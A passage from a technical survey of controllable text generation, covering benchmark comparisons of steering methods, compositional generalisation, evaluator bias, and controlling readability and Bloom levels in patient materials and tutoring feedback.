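Many of the features that appeared in only one SAE had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. The closest feature in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the hidden states, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

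A direction can steer text even if a second SAE wouldn't find it, so SAE features can still be useful for control. But an operator can't assume that the list of labels is complete. The model may represent sarcasm well even if no feature has the label "sarcasm". An operator who replaces one SAE with another may also lose features they relied on and have to test the new ones from scratch.

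## Which methods control best when tested on equal terms?

Most results so far come from researchers who tested their own methods with prompts and classifiers they chose. Lorandi and Belz instead re-ran 12 systems on the same texts and scored every output the same way.

To choose the systems, they searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, in September 2023. They found 44 papers with new ways to control sentiment, topic or keywords, ten of which came with published code and trained models. They left out two of the ten because their topics didn't match the others, then added CTRL, PPLM and two openly available chatbots, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat. Although the comparison is recent, most of the specialised systems build on GPT-2, from 2019, and the chatbots date from 2023.

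The systems continued 7,231 openings from four datasets, once for each requested value and with three random seeds. Three classifiers judged each attribute.

### Sentiment, topic and keywords

These are the averages of the three classifiers. The chatbots' scores are for a plain instruction without examples.

| System | How it steers | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | A prefix drawn from a learned space of attributes | 92.6% | 84.3% |
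| DisCup | Soft prompts trained with a classifier | 91.5% | – |
| GeDi | Two control codes reweight the output | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | A written instruction | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | A written instruction | 79.8% | 45.9% |
| PPLM | A classifier's gradient changes hidden states | 73.8% | 72.1% (science only) |
| BOLT | Trained adjustments to token scores | 63.6% | – |
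| CAT-PAW | Reweighted output, with a strength that varies by position | 61.1% | 62.0% (science only) |
| DExperts | An expert and an anti-expert reweight the output | 50.4% | – |
| CTRL | A control code | – | 40.6% |
| Chance | | 50% | 25% |

A prefix, a soft prompt, a pair of control codes and a plain English instruction scored within two points of each other on sentiment. Adding two examples to the instruction lowered the chatbots' scores, to 82.1% for Llama 2 and 65.8% for Falcon.

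The topic scores are not fully comparable. PPLM and CAT-PAW had no word lists for sports, business or world news, so they were tested only on science and technology, the topic on which the systems generally did best. CTRL had no code for world news and had to use "Fitness" for sports. The chatbots may have been at a disadvantage because they were asked to write about "World" without being told that it means international news in AG News, the dataset from which both the topic names and the classifiers come.

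In the keyword test, each request listed four words, such as "router", "Linux", "keyboard" and "server". A system called C BART, which inserts the words and revises the text around them, included all four every time. The chatbots and BOLT included all four in less than 30% of texts, although BOLT included at least one in 99% and Llama 2 in 90%. But C BART scored lower on fluency than both chatbots.

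### What happened to the published scores

For six of the systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their results with the original papers' results on the same openings:

| System and attribute | Original paper | Re-run |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
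| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

Five of the eight scores fell. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.31, in large part because of DExperts. Across the other seven pairs it was about 0.74, so published results may be a better guide to how a system performs elsewhere than the correlation for all eight would indicate.

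The DExperts result probably comes from a fault in the re-run. DExperts scored between 50.3% and 50.5% on all three classifiers, which is what a system would score if it never received the request. Another system, Multi CTG, was just as close to chance on both sentiment and topic. Lorandi and Belz treated each system's code as a black box and ran it with its published settings, so they could easily have missed such a fault.

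### Memory and speed

PPLM needed the least memory, 1.5 gigabytes, but took 37 seconds to write one text with a requested sentiment. Prior CTG took 0.35 seconds and 6.6 gigabytes, and GeDi took 2.8 seconds and 9.4 gigabytes. Llama 2 took 1.9 seconds but needed 138 gigabytes, far more than a single consumer graphics card holds. BOLT, which optimises its adjustments separately for each text, took 23 seconds for sentiment and nearly five minutes for keywords, so Lorandi and Belz ran its keyword test on only 35 openings.

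An organisation that already runs a large chatbot can control its output with an instruction at little extra cost. The memory figures therefore matter mainly to those who would install a model just to generate controlled text.

### Two attributes in one request

Lorandi and Belz also requested a sentiment and a topic together. For this test they took a majority vote of the classifiers, so the single-attribute scores below differ slightly from those above.

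| System | Sentiment alone | Sentiment, with a topic | Topic alone | Topic, with a sentiment | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.4% | 85.5% | 82.7% | 64.9% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 89.1% | 87.6% | 56.0% | 55.7% | 48.4% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 77.0% | 67.9% | 46.8% | 40.7% | 29.3% |

Prior CTG still came first, but its topic score dropped by 18 points when it also had to control sentiment. Llama 2's scores hardly dropped. Its share of texts with both attributes was about the product of its two separate scores (0.876 × 0.557 = 0.49), so nearly all of its trouble was with topics. PPLM got both right in 51.9% of texts, but again wrote only about science.

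### Combinations missing from the training data

Training data rarely covers every combination of attributes. A developer might have only positive reviews by men and negative reviews by women, but want a negative review by a man. Combining familiar attributes in new ways is called compositional generalisation. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark for it called CompMCTG.

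Its most demanding dataset, Fyelp, is the set of restaurant reviews that Bing and Shao later used, with 40 combinations of sentiment, tense, cuisine and author's gender. Zhong and colleagues divided these combinations in three ways:

- **One held out:** train on 39 combinations and test on the other one, repeating this for each of the 40.
- **Half held out:** train on 20 and test on 20, choosing the halves so that they differ as much as possible in which attributes occur together.
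- **Most held out:** train on only five combinations, the smallest number that can include every value at least once.

When the researchers split the combinations in half at random, CTRL did almost as well on new combinations as on familiar ones, because every pair of attributes had probably appeared together somewhere in training. When they made the halves deliberately different, CTRL's accuracy fell by about 6%.

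All the methods below ran on GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million parameters. Accuracy is the average over the four attributes, and chance is 42.5%. The first column of scores shows results after training on all 40 combinations.

| Method | None held out | One held out | Half held out | Most held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 42.4% | 42.5% | 40.6% | 41.6% |
| FUDGE | 53.9% | 41.7% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
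| Prior CTG | 59.1% | 54.6% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Soft prompts joined together | 64.2% | 64.6% | 54.8% | 45.6% |
| DCG, soft prompts computed from attribute names | 66.4% | 66.4% | 64.7% | 50.6% |
| Contrastive prefixes | 68.1% | 67.5% | 63.9% | 45.3% |
| CTRL | 69.0% | 68.3% | 65.3% | 59.8% |
| Meta-CTRL | – | 68.7% | 65.8% | – |

The scores understate how well the systems control the text, because the classifiers used to score them make mistakes even on real reviews. The classifiers identify sentiment correctly 98.7% of the time but gender only 70.7%. Their accuracy averages about 84% over the four attributes, so a system that wrote reviews just like the real ones would score about 84%.

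### Readable codes against trained vectors

With one combination held out, readable control codes (CTRL) and contrastive prefixes scored less than a point apart. With only five combinations to train on, CTRL scored 14 points higher, partly because the prefixes learned poorly from so little data. They reached only 59.7% even on the five combinations used in training.

On a second set of reviews, labelled for sentiment, tense and singular or plural, the prefixes learned without this trouble. They scored 90.7% on familiar combinations, against 85.4% for CTRL, but only 58.5% on new ones, against 64.1% for CTRL. Averaged over the benchmark's four datasets, prefixes did better than CTRL with one combination held out (80.4% against 75.1%) but worse with most of them held out (57.6% against 65.9%).

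One possible explanation is that GPT-2 has already learned something about the words in a code, whereas a prefix has no meaning before training. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because CTRL's training also changed all of GPT-2's weights, while prefix training kept them fixed.

Meta-CTRL uses the same codes but trains the model to cope with new combinations. At each step, the software takes a batch of training examples and computes what the weights θ would become after learning from it. It then tests those weights on a second batch, whose combinations mix the attributes of the first batch in new ways. The real update lowers both losses together:

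total loss = loss(θ, first batch) + λ · loss(θ after learning from the first batch, second batch)

This helped in nearly every test, but by only 0.4 points with one Fyelp combination held out and never by more than 3.6 points. It can't be used when each attribute value appears in only one combination in the training data.

### Why the classifier methods scored at chance

PPLM scored at chance even when training covered every combination, so poor generalisation does not explain its low score. FUDGE did somewhat better on combinations seen in training but fell to chance on new ones.

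The set-up made that fall almost inevitable. Zhong and colleagues gave each of these methods a single classifier with one output for each of the 40 combinations. The output for a held-out combination had no positive examples in training, so it could not learn to recognize that combination. With a separate classifier for each attribute, they could have scored a new combination by multiplying the scores for its attributes, as Bayes' rule suggests. They also ran PPLM with only three updates per token, while its developers used ten for sentiment. The results count against these particular versions, but they don't show that classifier steering can't combine attributes.

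Prior CTG, which ranked first in Lorandi and Belz's study, did poorly here for a different reason. It represents each attribute as a region in a vector space and searches for a point where the regions for the requested attributes overlap. Zhong and colleagues examined a closely related method and found overlaps for the attribute combinations in the training data, but almost none for other combinations.

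### What a small model leaves open

CompMCTG also included Llama 2 7B and ChatGPT, which scored 43.8% and 46.7% with one combination held out. These scores don't measure how well a chatbot follows a written request, because the researchers replaced the attributes with labels such as "cuisine-0" and gave the model five example reviews from which to work out what the labels meant. For a new combination, they drew the examples at random, so some requested labels might not have appeared in any of them.

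GPT-2 Medium was never trained to follow instructions, so the benchmark can't show how codes or prefixes compare with asking a model for a negative review of a Mexican restaurant. The ranking also may not hold for larger models. On one held-out Fyelp combination, Bing and Shao's label network gained almost 15 points when they replaced GPT-2 Medium with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, many times the gap between CTRL and contrastive prefixes.

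### Two styles, five levels each

*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested prompting alone on three more recent models, Llama 3.2 11B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 14B. Each prompt asked for one or two qualities at a level from 0 (absent) to 4 (as strong as possible). The pairs were humour and persuasiveness, clarity and politeness, and formality and assertiveness, chosen because people can easily imagine one quality without the other. The models wrote arguments, continued stories and turned structured data into sentences, with 75 test items for each task.

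GPT-4.1 then compared the five versions of each text two at a time and decided which had more of the quality. It saw each pair in both orders, since language models often favour a text because of its position. The wins gave a ranking, which the researchers compared with the requested order using Spearman's correlation. For five levels, this is

ρ = 1 − Σd² / 20

where d is the difference between a text's requested and actual rank. A perfect order gives 1. If levels 2 and 3 come out the wrong way round, two texts are each one place off, and ρ = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A random order gives 0 on average.

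These are the averages over all six qualities and three tasks:

| Model | One quality requested | Second quality at a fixed level | Second quality at random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

All three models lost some control when the prompt named a second quality, but Llama lost much more than Qwen. When the models turned data into sentences, Llama's correlation for humour fell from 0.73 to 0.31 with persuasiveness held fixed, and to 0.17 with persuasiveness varying. Qwen's fell from 0.90 to 0.84 and 0.81 respectively.

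Clarity was the hardest quality to control. Llama showed no control over it in arguments, even when the prompt asked for nothing else. In Gemma's stories, adding politeness to the prompt cut the correlation for clarity from 0.92 to 0.35. If clarity were excluded, Gemma's overall average would fall only from 0.97 to 0.85 when the prompt set a second quality at a fixed level.

Llama 2's small losses in Lorandi and Belz's test don't contradict this. Writing a positive text about sport involves two separate choices, the topic and the attitude towards it. But humour and persuasiveness both affect how every sentence is written, and the model also has to judge how strong to make each.

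A high correlation does not mean that the levels were right. ρ would still be 1 if all five versions were in order but the one at level 4 was only slightly funnier than the one at level 0. Labroo and colleagues chose prompting partly because it had done so well on AxBench, and did not compare it with steering on these pairs. Their results therefore show where prompting works poorly, but not whether another method would do better.

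### Steering several attributes in diffusion models

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) compared prompts and steering in diffusion language models, which, like Steerling, build up their text over many steps. They steered sentiment, topic and style (more formal or less formal, depending on the model) in four models. They used SAE features and found that attributes take shape at different times. In MDLM, a 124-million-parameter model, the features for topic reached half their final change after 2% of the steps, and those for sentiment after 23%.

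Pushing equally hard at every step therefore wastes much of the effort. Suppose there are only two steps, and a push of strength 1 changes the attribute by 3 in the first and by 1 in the second. The damage to the text grows with the square of the push. Two pushes of strength 1 change the attribute by 4, while pushes of 1.34 and 0.45 change it by about 4.5 and do the same total damage (1.34² + 0.45² ≈ 2). The researchers' adaptive method therefore pushes hardest when the attribute's features normally grow fastest.

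They tested each pair of attributes and all three together. The table averages these four tests. The percentage is the average probability that outside classifiers gave to the requested attributes, and the number after it is a language model's rating of fluency from 1 to 5.

| Model | No steering | Written instruction | Difference of means | SAE, constant | SAE, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
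| MDLM, 124 million | 34.2%, 2.3 | – | 77.3%, 1.4 | 75.8%, 2.0 | 78.0%, 2.0 |
| SEDD, 124 million | 33.3%, 2.2 | – | 92.2%, 2.0 | 89.7%, 2.0 | 88.6%, 2.1 |
| LLaDA, 8 billion | 35.1%, 3.6 | 57.0%, 3.2 | 48.1%, 3.5 | 84.1%, 2.2 | 76.5%, 2.8 |
| DREAM, 7 billion | 30.8%, 3.8 | 53.5%, 3.4 | 84.7%, 2.2 | 95.3%, 1.7 | 95.8%, 1.3 |

The adaptive method did only slightly worse when steering several attributes at once than when steering single attributes, where it averaged 89.1% on MDLM and 98.8% on DREAM. Features for different attributes overlapped only slightly, so their effects could be added together. Still, steering one attribute could shift others. On MDLM, constant steering moved untargeted attributes by up to 57 points, and adaptive steering by up to 33.

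SAE steering beat the written instruction by a wide margin here, the reverse of the AxBench result, but it also damaged the text far more. On DREAM, adaptive steering reduced fluency from 3.8 to 1.3, although the researchers said they would accept only settings that kept at least half the original rating. The steering methods also had an advantage because the researchers tried 20 strengths for each and kept the one with the highest classifier scores, while an instruction has no strength to tune.

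Making the steering adaptive mainly improved the quality of the text. When control was equal, adaptive steering produced better text than constant steering in 82% of comparisons. When quality was equal, it had more control in only 47%.

### How much depends on the evaluator

Prior CTG ranks first in Lorandi and Belz's sentiment test because of one of the three classifiers used for scoring. On the other two, GeDi averaged 96.3% and Prior CTG 92.8%. The third, which came from Prior CTG's developers, gave GeDi 81.0% and Prior CTG 92.3%, enough to put Prior CTG ahead in the overall average. That classifier misses about 27% of positive texts when tested on real reviews, and GeDi's weaker results were on requests for positive text. When the three classifiers vote instead of being averaged, GeDi ranks first with 97.4%.

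The choice of classifier also affects topic scores. PPLM scored 81.9% with the classifier from Prior CTG's developers, higher than Prior CTG scored with it, but 65.9% with another classifier.

Measures of fluency can disagree just as badly. By average perplexity, Falcon's sentiment texts were about 19 times worse than GeDi's (1,911 against 99). SLOR, the score that adjusts for rare words, put Falcon ahead. It subtracts the log-probability that the words would have without any context, p_u:

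SLOR = (1/n) · [ln p(text) − ln p_u(text)]

The two measures ranked sentiment texts almost identically when only the specialised systems were compared, but including the chatbots removed nearly all the correlation. On LLaDA, perplexity failed in the other direction by improving as the text got worse. Constant steering of several attributes made the text repetitive and reduced its fluency rating from 3.6 to 2.2, while perplexity fell from 7.1 to 5.3.

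Human ratings support the overall pattern of results on CompMCTG. Three annotators scored texts from 1 to 5 on how well they matched a held-out combination of attributes. They gave contrastive prefixes 4.0, CTRL 3.8, and both PPLM and FUDGE about 2. They also rated CTRL's text more fluent than the prefixes' (3.9 against 3.1). The sample was small, with ten texts per method from each dataset.

An evaluator is least trustworthy when it resembles the classifier that did the steering. This doubt also applied to K-Steering. Bing and Shao's inverted codes are the extreme case, since they satisfied only the model's own classifiers. Shared training data creates a milder version of the problem. In CompMCTG, the generators and the evaluating classifiers learned from the same collections of reviews, so a generator could score higher by copying quirks that the classifiers had also learned to associate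 with, for example, reviews by women.

Zhou and colleagues came closer to the extreme case when they steered style. To find the features for informal writing in LLaDA and DREAM, they used film reviews labelled by a formality classifier, and they cite the same classifier for scoring the steered text. If it wrongly counts lower-case letters or exclamation marks as informality, steering will produce more of them and the score will rise. Scoring the same texts with an unrelated formality classifier, or asking people to rate their style, would show how much of the measured control comes from using one classifier for both steps.

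## Which controls fit text to a reader's level?

A language teacher may want a chatbot to use only words that a ten-year-old has already learned, and a hospital may want to give patients instructions they can follow at home. Both need to control the difficulty of a text as well as its content. US health organisations usually recommend that patient materials read at a fifth- to sixth-grade level (ages of about 10 to 12). The average US reader manages about eighth grade, according to *Challenges of using generative artificial intelligence for diabetes patient education*. It cites a study in which researchers simplified advice on diabetic foot care from grade 11 to grade 6, and the share of students who understood it without help rose from less than 20% to more than 60%.

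Human writers seldom meet the recommended sixth-grade reading level. In *Comparison of the readability of ChatGPT and Bard in medical communication*, only 2.1% of 2,585 patient materials from leading medical journals met it. Chatbots don't meet it by default either. In *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions*, the median grade level of answers ranged from 12.2 for Gemini 3 Pro to 16.4 for Qwen3-Max.

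### What readability formulas measure

These grades come from the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs. *The Biased Oracle* (2025) gives the formula as

grade = 0.39 · (words / sentences) + 11.8 · (syllables / words) − 15.59

Take a sentence from an imaginary letter to a patient: "Your blood test was normal, but a normal test cannot rule out the disease, so you must come back in June." It has 21 words and 25 syllables, so its grade is

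0.39 × 21 + 11.8 × 25/21 − 15.59 ≈ 6.6

Replacing the two commas with full stops splits the same words into three sentences averaging seven words each. The first term falls from 8.19 to 2.73 and the grade to 1.2, the level of a six-year-old. But the patient still has to understand how someone with a normal result can have the disease. Deleting "but" and "so" leaves the grade at 1.2, although those words explain how the three statements fit together. "Rule out" may puzzle a language learner, but the formula counts it as two easy words.

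Medical names cause the opposite problem. A leaflet on hyperaldosteronism has to name the condition, and each use raises the grade even if the leaflet explains it well. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* therefore calls sixth grade a demanding target for such subjects, and points out that formulas measure neither comprehension nor accuracy. Other common formulas, such as the Gunning Fog Index and the Coleman-Liau Index, have similar limits. Both use sentence length, which Gunning Fog combines with the share of words with three or more syllables and Coleman-Liau with letters per word.

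Testing readers gives more direct evidence. In a 2025 Google study, *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, 4,563 people read texts on subjects such as medicine and law, either in their original form or simplified by a language model. The share of questions answered correctly was 3.9 percentage points higher among those who read the simplified versions.

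### Eleven measurements in the instruction

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Language Difficulty in Dialogues with Linguistic Features*, trained models at Alibaba to hold conversations with children learning English. Like MCTune, their method writes measured attributes into the instruction as numbers. Four of the 11 are readability scores: the three formulas above and Flesch Reading Ease, where a higher score means easier text. Five describe syntax, such as the length of the reply and the depth of its most deeply nested sentence. The last two are the shares of words found on an elementary-school list of about 2,000 words and on a 6,000-word list that also covers middle school.

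The training data started from about 18,000 conversations in a textbook app for pupils in grades 3 to 9. For each conversation, the model Qwen-plus wrote six replies, one for each level of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), a scale of language ability from A1 for beginners to C2 for the most advanced. The researchers measured the 11 features of every reply and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the roughly 100,000 resulting examples. They then used preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of replies to favour the better one. The worse reply in each pair either had the wrong features or failed to do what the conversation required.

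To measure difficulty, they combined the features into an index called Dilaprix. Each feature x gets a score from 0 to 1:

score = (x − low) / (high − low)

Here "low" and "high" are the feature's 5th and 95th percentiles in the textbook dialogues. Values below that range count as 0, and values above it count as 1. For the three features on which higher means easier, the researchers subtract the score from 1. Dilaprix is the average of the 11 scores. "Thank you for coming, Lily. Do you like meat?" gets 0.08, while a version with the phrases "gastronomical inquiry" and "affinity for meat" gets 0.81.

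In the main test, the researchers requested the same score, t, for all 11 features, so perfect control would give a Dilaprix equal to t. For comparison, they prompted Qwen-plus with CEFR levels and a few examples. Another model judged a reply successful if it fitted the conversation naturally and carried out the lesson's current task.

| Setting | Prompting: Dilaprix | Prompting: success | Tuned Llama: Dilaprix | Tuned Llama: success |
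|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, or t = 0 | 0.22 | 93.2% | 0.08 | 86.3% |
| A2, or t = 0.2 | 0.23 | 95.9% | 0.19 | 94.6% |
| B1, or t = 0.4 | 0.39 | 91.7% | 0.36 | 97.5% |
| B2, or t = 0.6 | 0.49 | 93.5% | 0.55 | 99.1% |
| C1, or t = 0.8 | 0.52 | 91.3% | 0.70 | 97.7% |
| C2, or t = 1 | 0.69 | 79.0% | 0.85 | 95.3% |

Prompting hardly distinguished A1 from A2, or B2 from C1. The preference-tuned Llama covered a wider range, and its replies at any one setting varied less, with an average standard deviation of 0.086 compared with 0.153 for prompting. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the wider range, because when Llama was trained on the same kind of data with CEFR descriptions in place of the numbers, its Dilaprix scores ranged only from 0.21 to 0.67. That model had learned what a typical A1 reply looks like, but the numbers let a user request a simpler one.

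### Very simple replies and mixed settings

The tuned Llama had its lowest success rate at the easiest setting, even after preference tuning raised the rate there from 80.6% to 86.3%. Some lesson tasks don't fit into a very short, simple reply. In one, the model has to say that it likes drawing mountains because they look beautiful, then ask Tom what he thinks about drawing at the park. In a separate test on Qwen, removing reply length from the list of features made easy replies more successful and barely reduced the range of difficulty.

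Because every feature has its own number, a teacher can also request simple words in complex sentences, or the reverse. The researchers tested this by setting vocabulary and the readability formulas to one value and syntax to another:

| Requested | Vocabulary score | Syntax score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary 0.2, syntax 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 98.9% |
| Vocabulary 0.8, syntax 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 91.5% |

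Both scores moved toward the requested values but did not reach them. Combining hard words with simple sentences led to more failures, perhaps because short sentences again left too little room for the task.

### Does Dilaprix measure difficulty?

Dilaprix averages the same features that the model was trained to match. A wide range of Dilaprix scores therefore shows that the model follows the feature values, but not that pupils would find the replies easier or harder. Dilaprix also favours the feature-trained models over prompting, since the CEFR prompts didn't include those values.

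To check the Dilaprix index, three experts judged which utterance was harder in each of the 4,950 possible pairs of 100 utterances from textbook dialogues. An utterance's difficulty score was the share of its pairs in which an expert judged it harder, averaged over the three experts. Dilaprix had a correlation of 0.950 with these scores, higher than the average correlation of 0.935 among the experts. This comparison slightly favors the index, because averaging the experts' judgments reduces the effect of individual quirks.

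The experts were also asked to consider rare words, long sentences and complex grammar, which are largely what Dilaprix measures. Their agreement with it is still informative, because the instructions also covered metaphor, ambiguity and clarity of meaning, which it doesn't measure. But the experts judged a sample of textbook dialogue, where long sentences and hard ideas probably tend to go together. A model trained to hit the measured values can shorten sentences without making the ideas easier, as the full stops did in the letter to the patient.

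Better evidence comes from CEFR-SP, a separate program that rates sentences from 0 (A1) to 5 (C2) and whose ratings had a correlation of 0.839 with the experts'. On this scale, replies ranged from 1.08 to 2.30 with prompting and from 0.69 to 2.47 with the preference-tuned Qwen. Qwen's range was 47% wider than prompting's, compared with 76% wider on Dilaprix, so its advantage was smaller but still present on a measure it was not trained on. Neither system's hardest replies scored above the middle of the scale, which is between B1 and B2. Xu and colleagues did not test whether pupils understood the replies better or learned more from them.

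### Grade levels for patients

Earlier systems used a single number for reading level. In *ReadCtrl*, Tran, Yao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on instructions to write text "with a readability score around" a given value, using the average of four readability formulas as the score. On three datasets that the model hadn't trained on, its text missed the requested score by an average of 1.7 to 2.2 grade levels, compared with 2.2 to 3.4 for GPT-4.

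ReadCtrl had a win rate of 52.1% to GPT-4's 35.7% in a human comparison on 36 inputs, according to the paper's abstract, though a later section gives ReadCtrl's rate as 49.4%. The judges were adults, not pupils from the requested grades. A linguist found that all of the ReadCtrl texts written for grade 2 had short, straightforward sentences, but only 76% had very simple vocabulary. Shortening sentences is also the easiest way to lower a text's score on readability formulas.

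Prompting was a weak alternative at the time. Farajidizaji, Raina and Gales (2023), in *Is it Possible to Modify Text to a Target Readability Level?*, asked ChatGPT and Llama 2 to rewrite passages for eight levels, from fifth grade to professional. Only 21 to 24% of the rewrites matched the target level, while returning the original unchanged would have scored 12.5%. Harder originals also tended to produce harder rewrites. In *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels* (2023), GPT-3.5's summaries for an 11-year-old and for a college student were only about two grades apart, at 12.5 and 14.8 on the Automated Readability Index.

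MedReadCtrl (Tran, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a medical successor to ReadCtrl, is a Llama 3 model trained on medical as well as general text. Its average error on three medical datasets was 2.00 grades, compared with 2.36 for GPT-4. That is a small difference, yet experts preferred its texts in 71.7% of comparisons and GPT-4's in 23.3%. The gap was widest at grade 2, where the experts' average rating for clarity was 4.3 for MedReadCtrl and 2.9 for GPT-4. Between grade 8 and grade 2, however, average ratings for accuracy fell for both models, from 4.8 to 4.3 for MedReadCtrl and from 4.4 to 4.1 for GPT-4.

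That comparison did not include the newer chatbots that patients are likely to use. Will, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Readability of Online Patient Education Materials Using Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rewrite existing patient materials. According to the summary in the bowel disease study, the rewrites were easier to read but did not consistently reach a sixth-grade reading level.

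Lowering a text's reading level doesn't necessarily make it less accurate. In *Ability of Large Language Models to Answer Patients' Questions*, specialists rated materials that three chatbots wrote about uncommon retinal conditions. Asking the chatbots for a seventh-grade level made no significant difference to accuracy or completeness, and led to far fewer complaints about jargon. The specialists still found gaps that no readability formula would detect, most often missing advice on long-term monitoring.

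Researchers have also tried using readability formulas as rewards during training. *RephQA* (2025) proposes a reward that rises as a health answer approaches a grade 6 reading level and as its share of professional terms falls. If the reward depended only on grade level, a model could earn much of it by splitting sentences.

### Steering the level of thinking in feedback

A teacher may also want to control what kind of thinking a text requires. Bloom's taxonomy, which is common in education, sorts thinking into six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. In feedback on a student's program, "remember" might mean recalling what a pointer is, and "create" might mean suggesting a new design.

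Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas steer feedback between these levels in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, a study from May 2026. They change the attention queries, the vectors that determine how much weight a model gives to each earlier token. The method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune Phi-3 Mini, a small open model, on feedback about C++ exercises. Then freeze it and train a sparse autoencoder on the queries of each attention head in layer 15.
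2. Encode the training feedback for each level and average the feature values. This average is the level's prototype, c.
3. Have the model write feedback as usual, encode it as z, and compute d, the squared distance from z to each of the six prototypes.
4. Turn the distances into probabilities and repeatedly move z in the direction that makes the requested level more probable.
5. Decode the result into queries, put them back into the model and continue generating.

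The probability of level k is

p(k) = exp(−d_k) / Σⱼ exp(−d_j)

This score plays the part of PPLM's classifier. Its gradient is simpler than the procedure suggests, because z cancels out except through the probabilities:

gradient of ln p(target) = 2 · (c_target − Σⱼ p(j) · c_j)

Each step therefore points from a weighted average of the prototypes towards the prototype of the requested level, and the steps shrink as that level becomes more probable. Suppose there are only two levels, "evaluate" with its prototype at 0 and "create" with its prototype at 2, and the requested level is "create". If the feedback's position z starts at 0.5, the probability of "create" is 0.12 and the weighted average is 0.24, so the gradient is 2 × (2 − 0.24) = 3.52. Adding a tenth of the gradient moves z to 0.85 and raises the probability of "create" to 0.36.

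To test the method, GPT-4o and Claude classified the steered feedback. The baselines included CAA, the difference-of-means method, and several other ways to change the queries. These are the shares of texts at the requested level, averaged over the six levels:

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient on sparse query features | 25.4% | 27.1% |
| CAA | 22.2% | 25.0% |
| Gradient on ordinary queries | 21.1% | 21.3% |
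| Gradient on sparse features, with a penalty for leaving the starting point | 18.3% | 18.9% |
| Fixed vector in sparse query features | 17.1% | 17.3% |
| Fixed vector in ordinary queries | 16.5% | 16.7% |

A system that ignored the request would average 16.7%, since its shares at the six levels add up to 100%. The best method is only 9 to 10 points above chance and 2 to 3 points above CAA. Another baseline, which steers selected attention heads, scored below chance with both judges. The penalty made almost all feedback "evaluate", the model's usual level, because it kept codes near those of the text that needed to change. Bing and Shao's penalties had helped because they kept codes near those of real texts.

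Even with the best method, GPT-4o classified more feedback as "evaluate" than as any other level, whichever level the researchers requested. It classified 18.4% of feedback as "create" when they requested "create", hardly more than when they requested "remember" (17.8%). Claude's classifications showed a larger difference, 24.7% against 13.8%.

On AxBench's ratings, the feedback scored close to the maximum of 2 for fluency and relevance to the topic, but for four of the six levels it scored below 0.5 for demonstrating the requested level. The combined scores are not comparable with AxBench's because they are calculated from average ratings rather than from each response's ratings.

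Fitting text to a reader's level is difficult partly because the model's internal representations of different levels overlap. In an earlier version of *Steered Generation via Gradient Descent on Sparse Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2025) tried to identify a text's level from its nearest prototype. This worked for 38% of texts at the layer and sparsity setting they used for steering.

The main results don't include figures for a plain written request. Examples in the prompt helped the unsteered model, and more examples helped further. In the earlier version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the training feedback for all six levels from prompts, so written instructions probably work much better on a stronger model. Steering may still be useful to a school that must run a small model on its own computers.

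Feedback can also match the requested level but be wrong. One student's function for reversing a list starts swapping one position past the end. When steered towards "evaluate", the model praised the function's "appropriate boundary management". A language model acting as judge also missed the error, and judged this feedback more effective than the feedback from steering ordinary queries.

### What a teacher could inspect and adjust

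| | Measured features | Written CEFR level | Sparse query features |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the teacher sets | Up to 11 numbers | A level and its description | One of six levels, and a step size |
| How to check the result | Measure the reply | Compare it with the description | Read and classify the feedback |
| How to add a property | Write a program to measure it, then retrain | Add a sentence to the prompt | Collect labelled examples and compute prototypes |

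In the dialogue system, a teacher can see which request the model missed. If a reply has too many difficult words, the teacher can raise the share of words from the elementary list without changing the grammar settings. But few teachers would know what to enter for the number of subtrees in a sentence. Even "utterance length" can be misleading, because it counts punctuation, as MCTune's word count does. A single slider for t, with separate controls for vocabulary and syntax, would probably be more practical.

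The name of a Bloom level is easier to understand than most of those numbers, but it explains little about how the steering works. The sparse features have no labels, and a prototype is their average over many texts. If feedback comes out as "evaluate" instead of "create", a teacher could change the step size but couldn't tell which feature to adjust. Health writers already have a more readable alternative, the Sydney Health Literacy Lab's editor. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes how it gives writers feedback on matters such as readability and passive voice, and leaves the rewriting to them.

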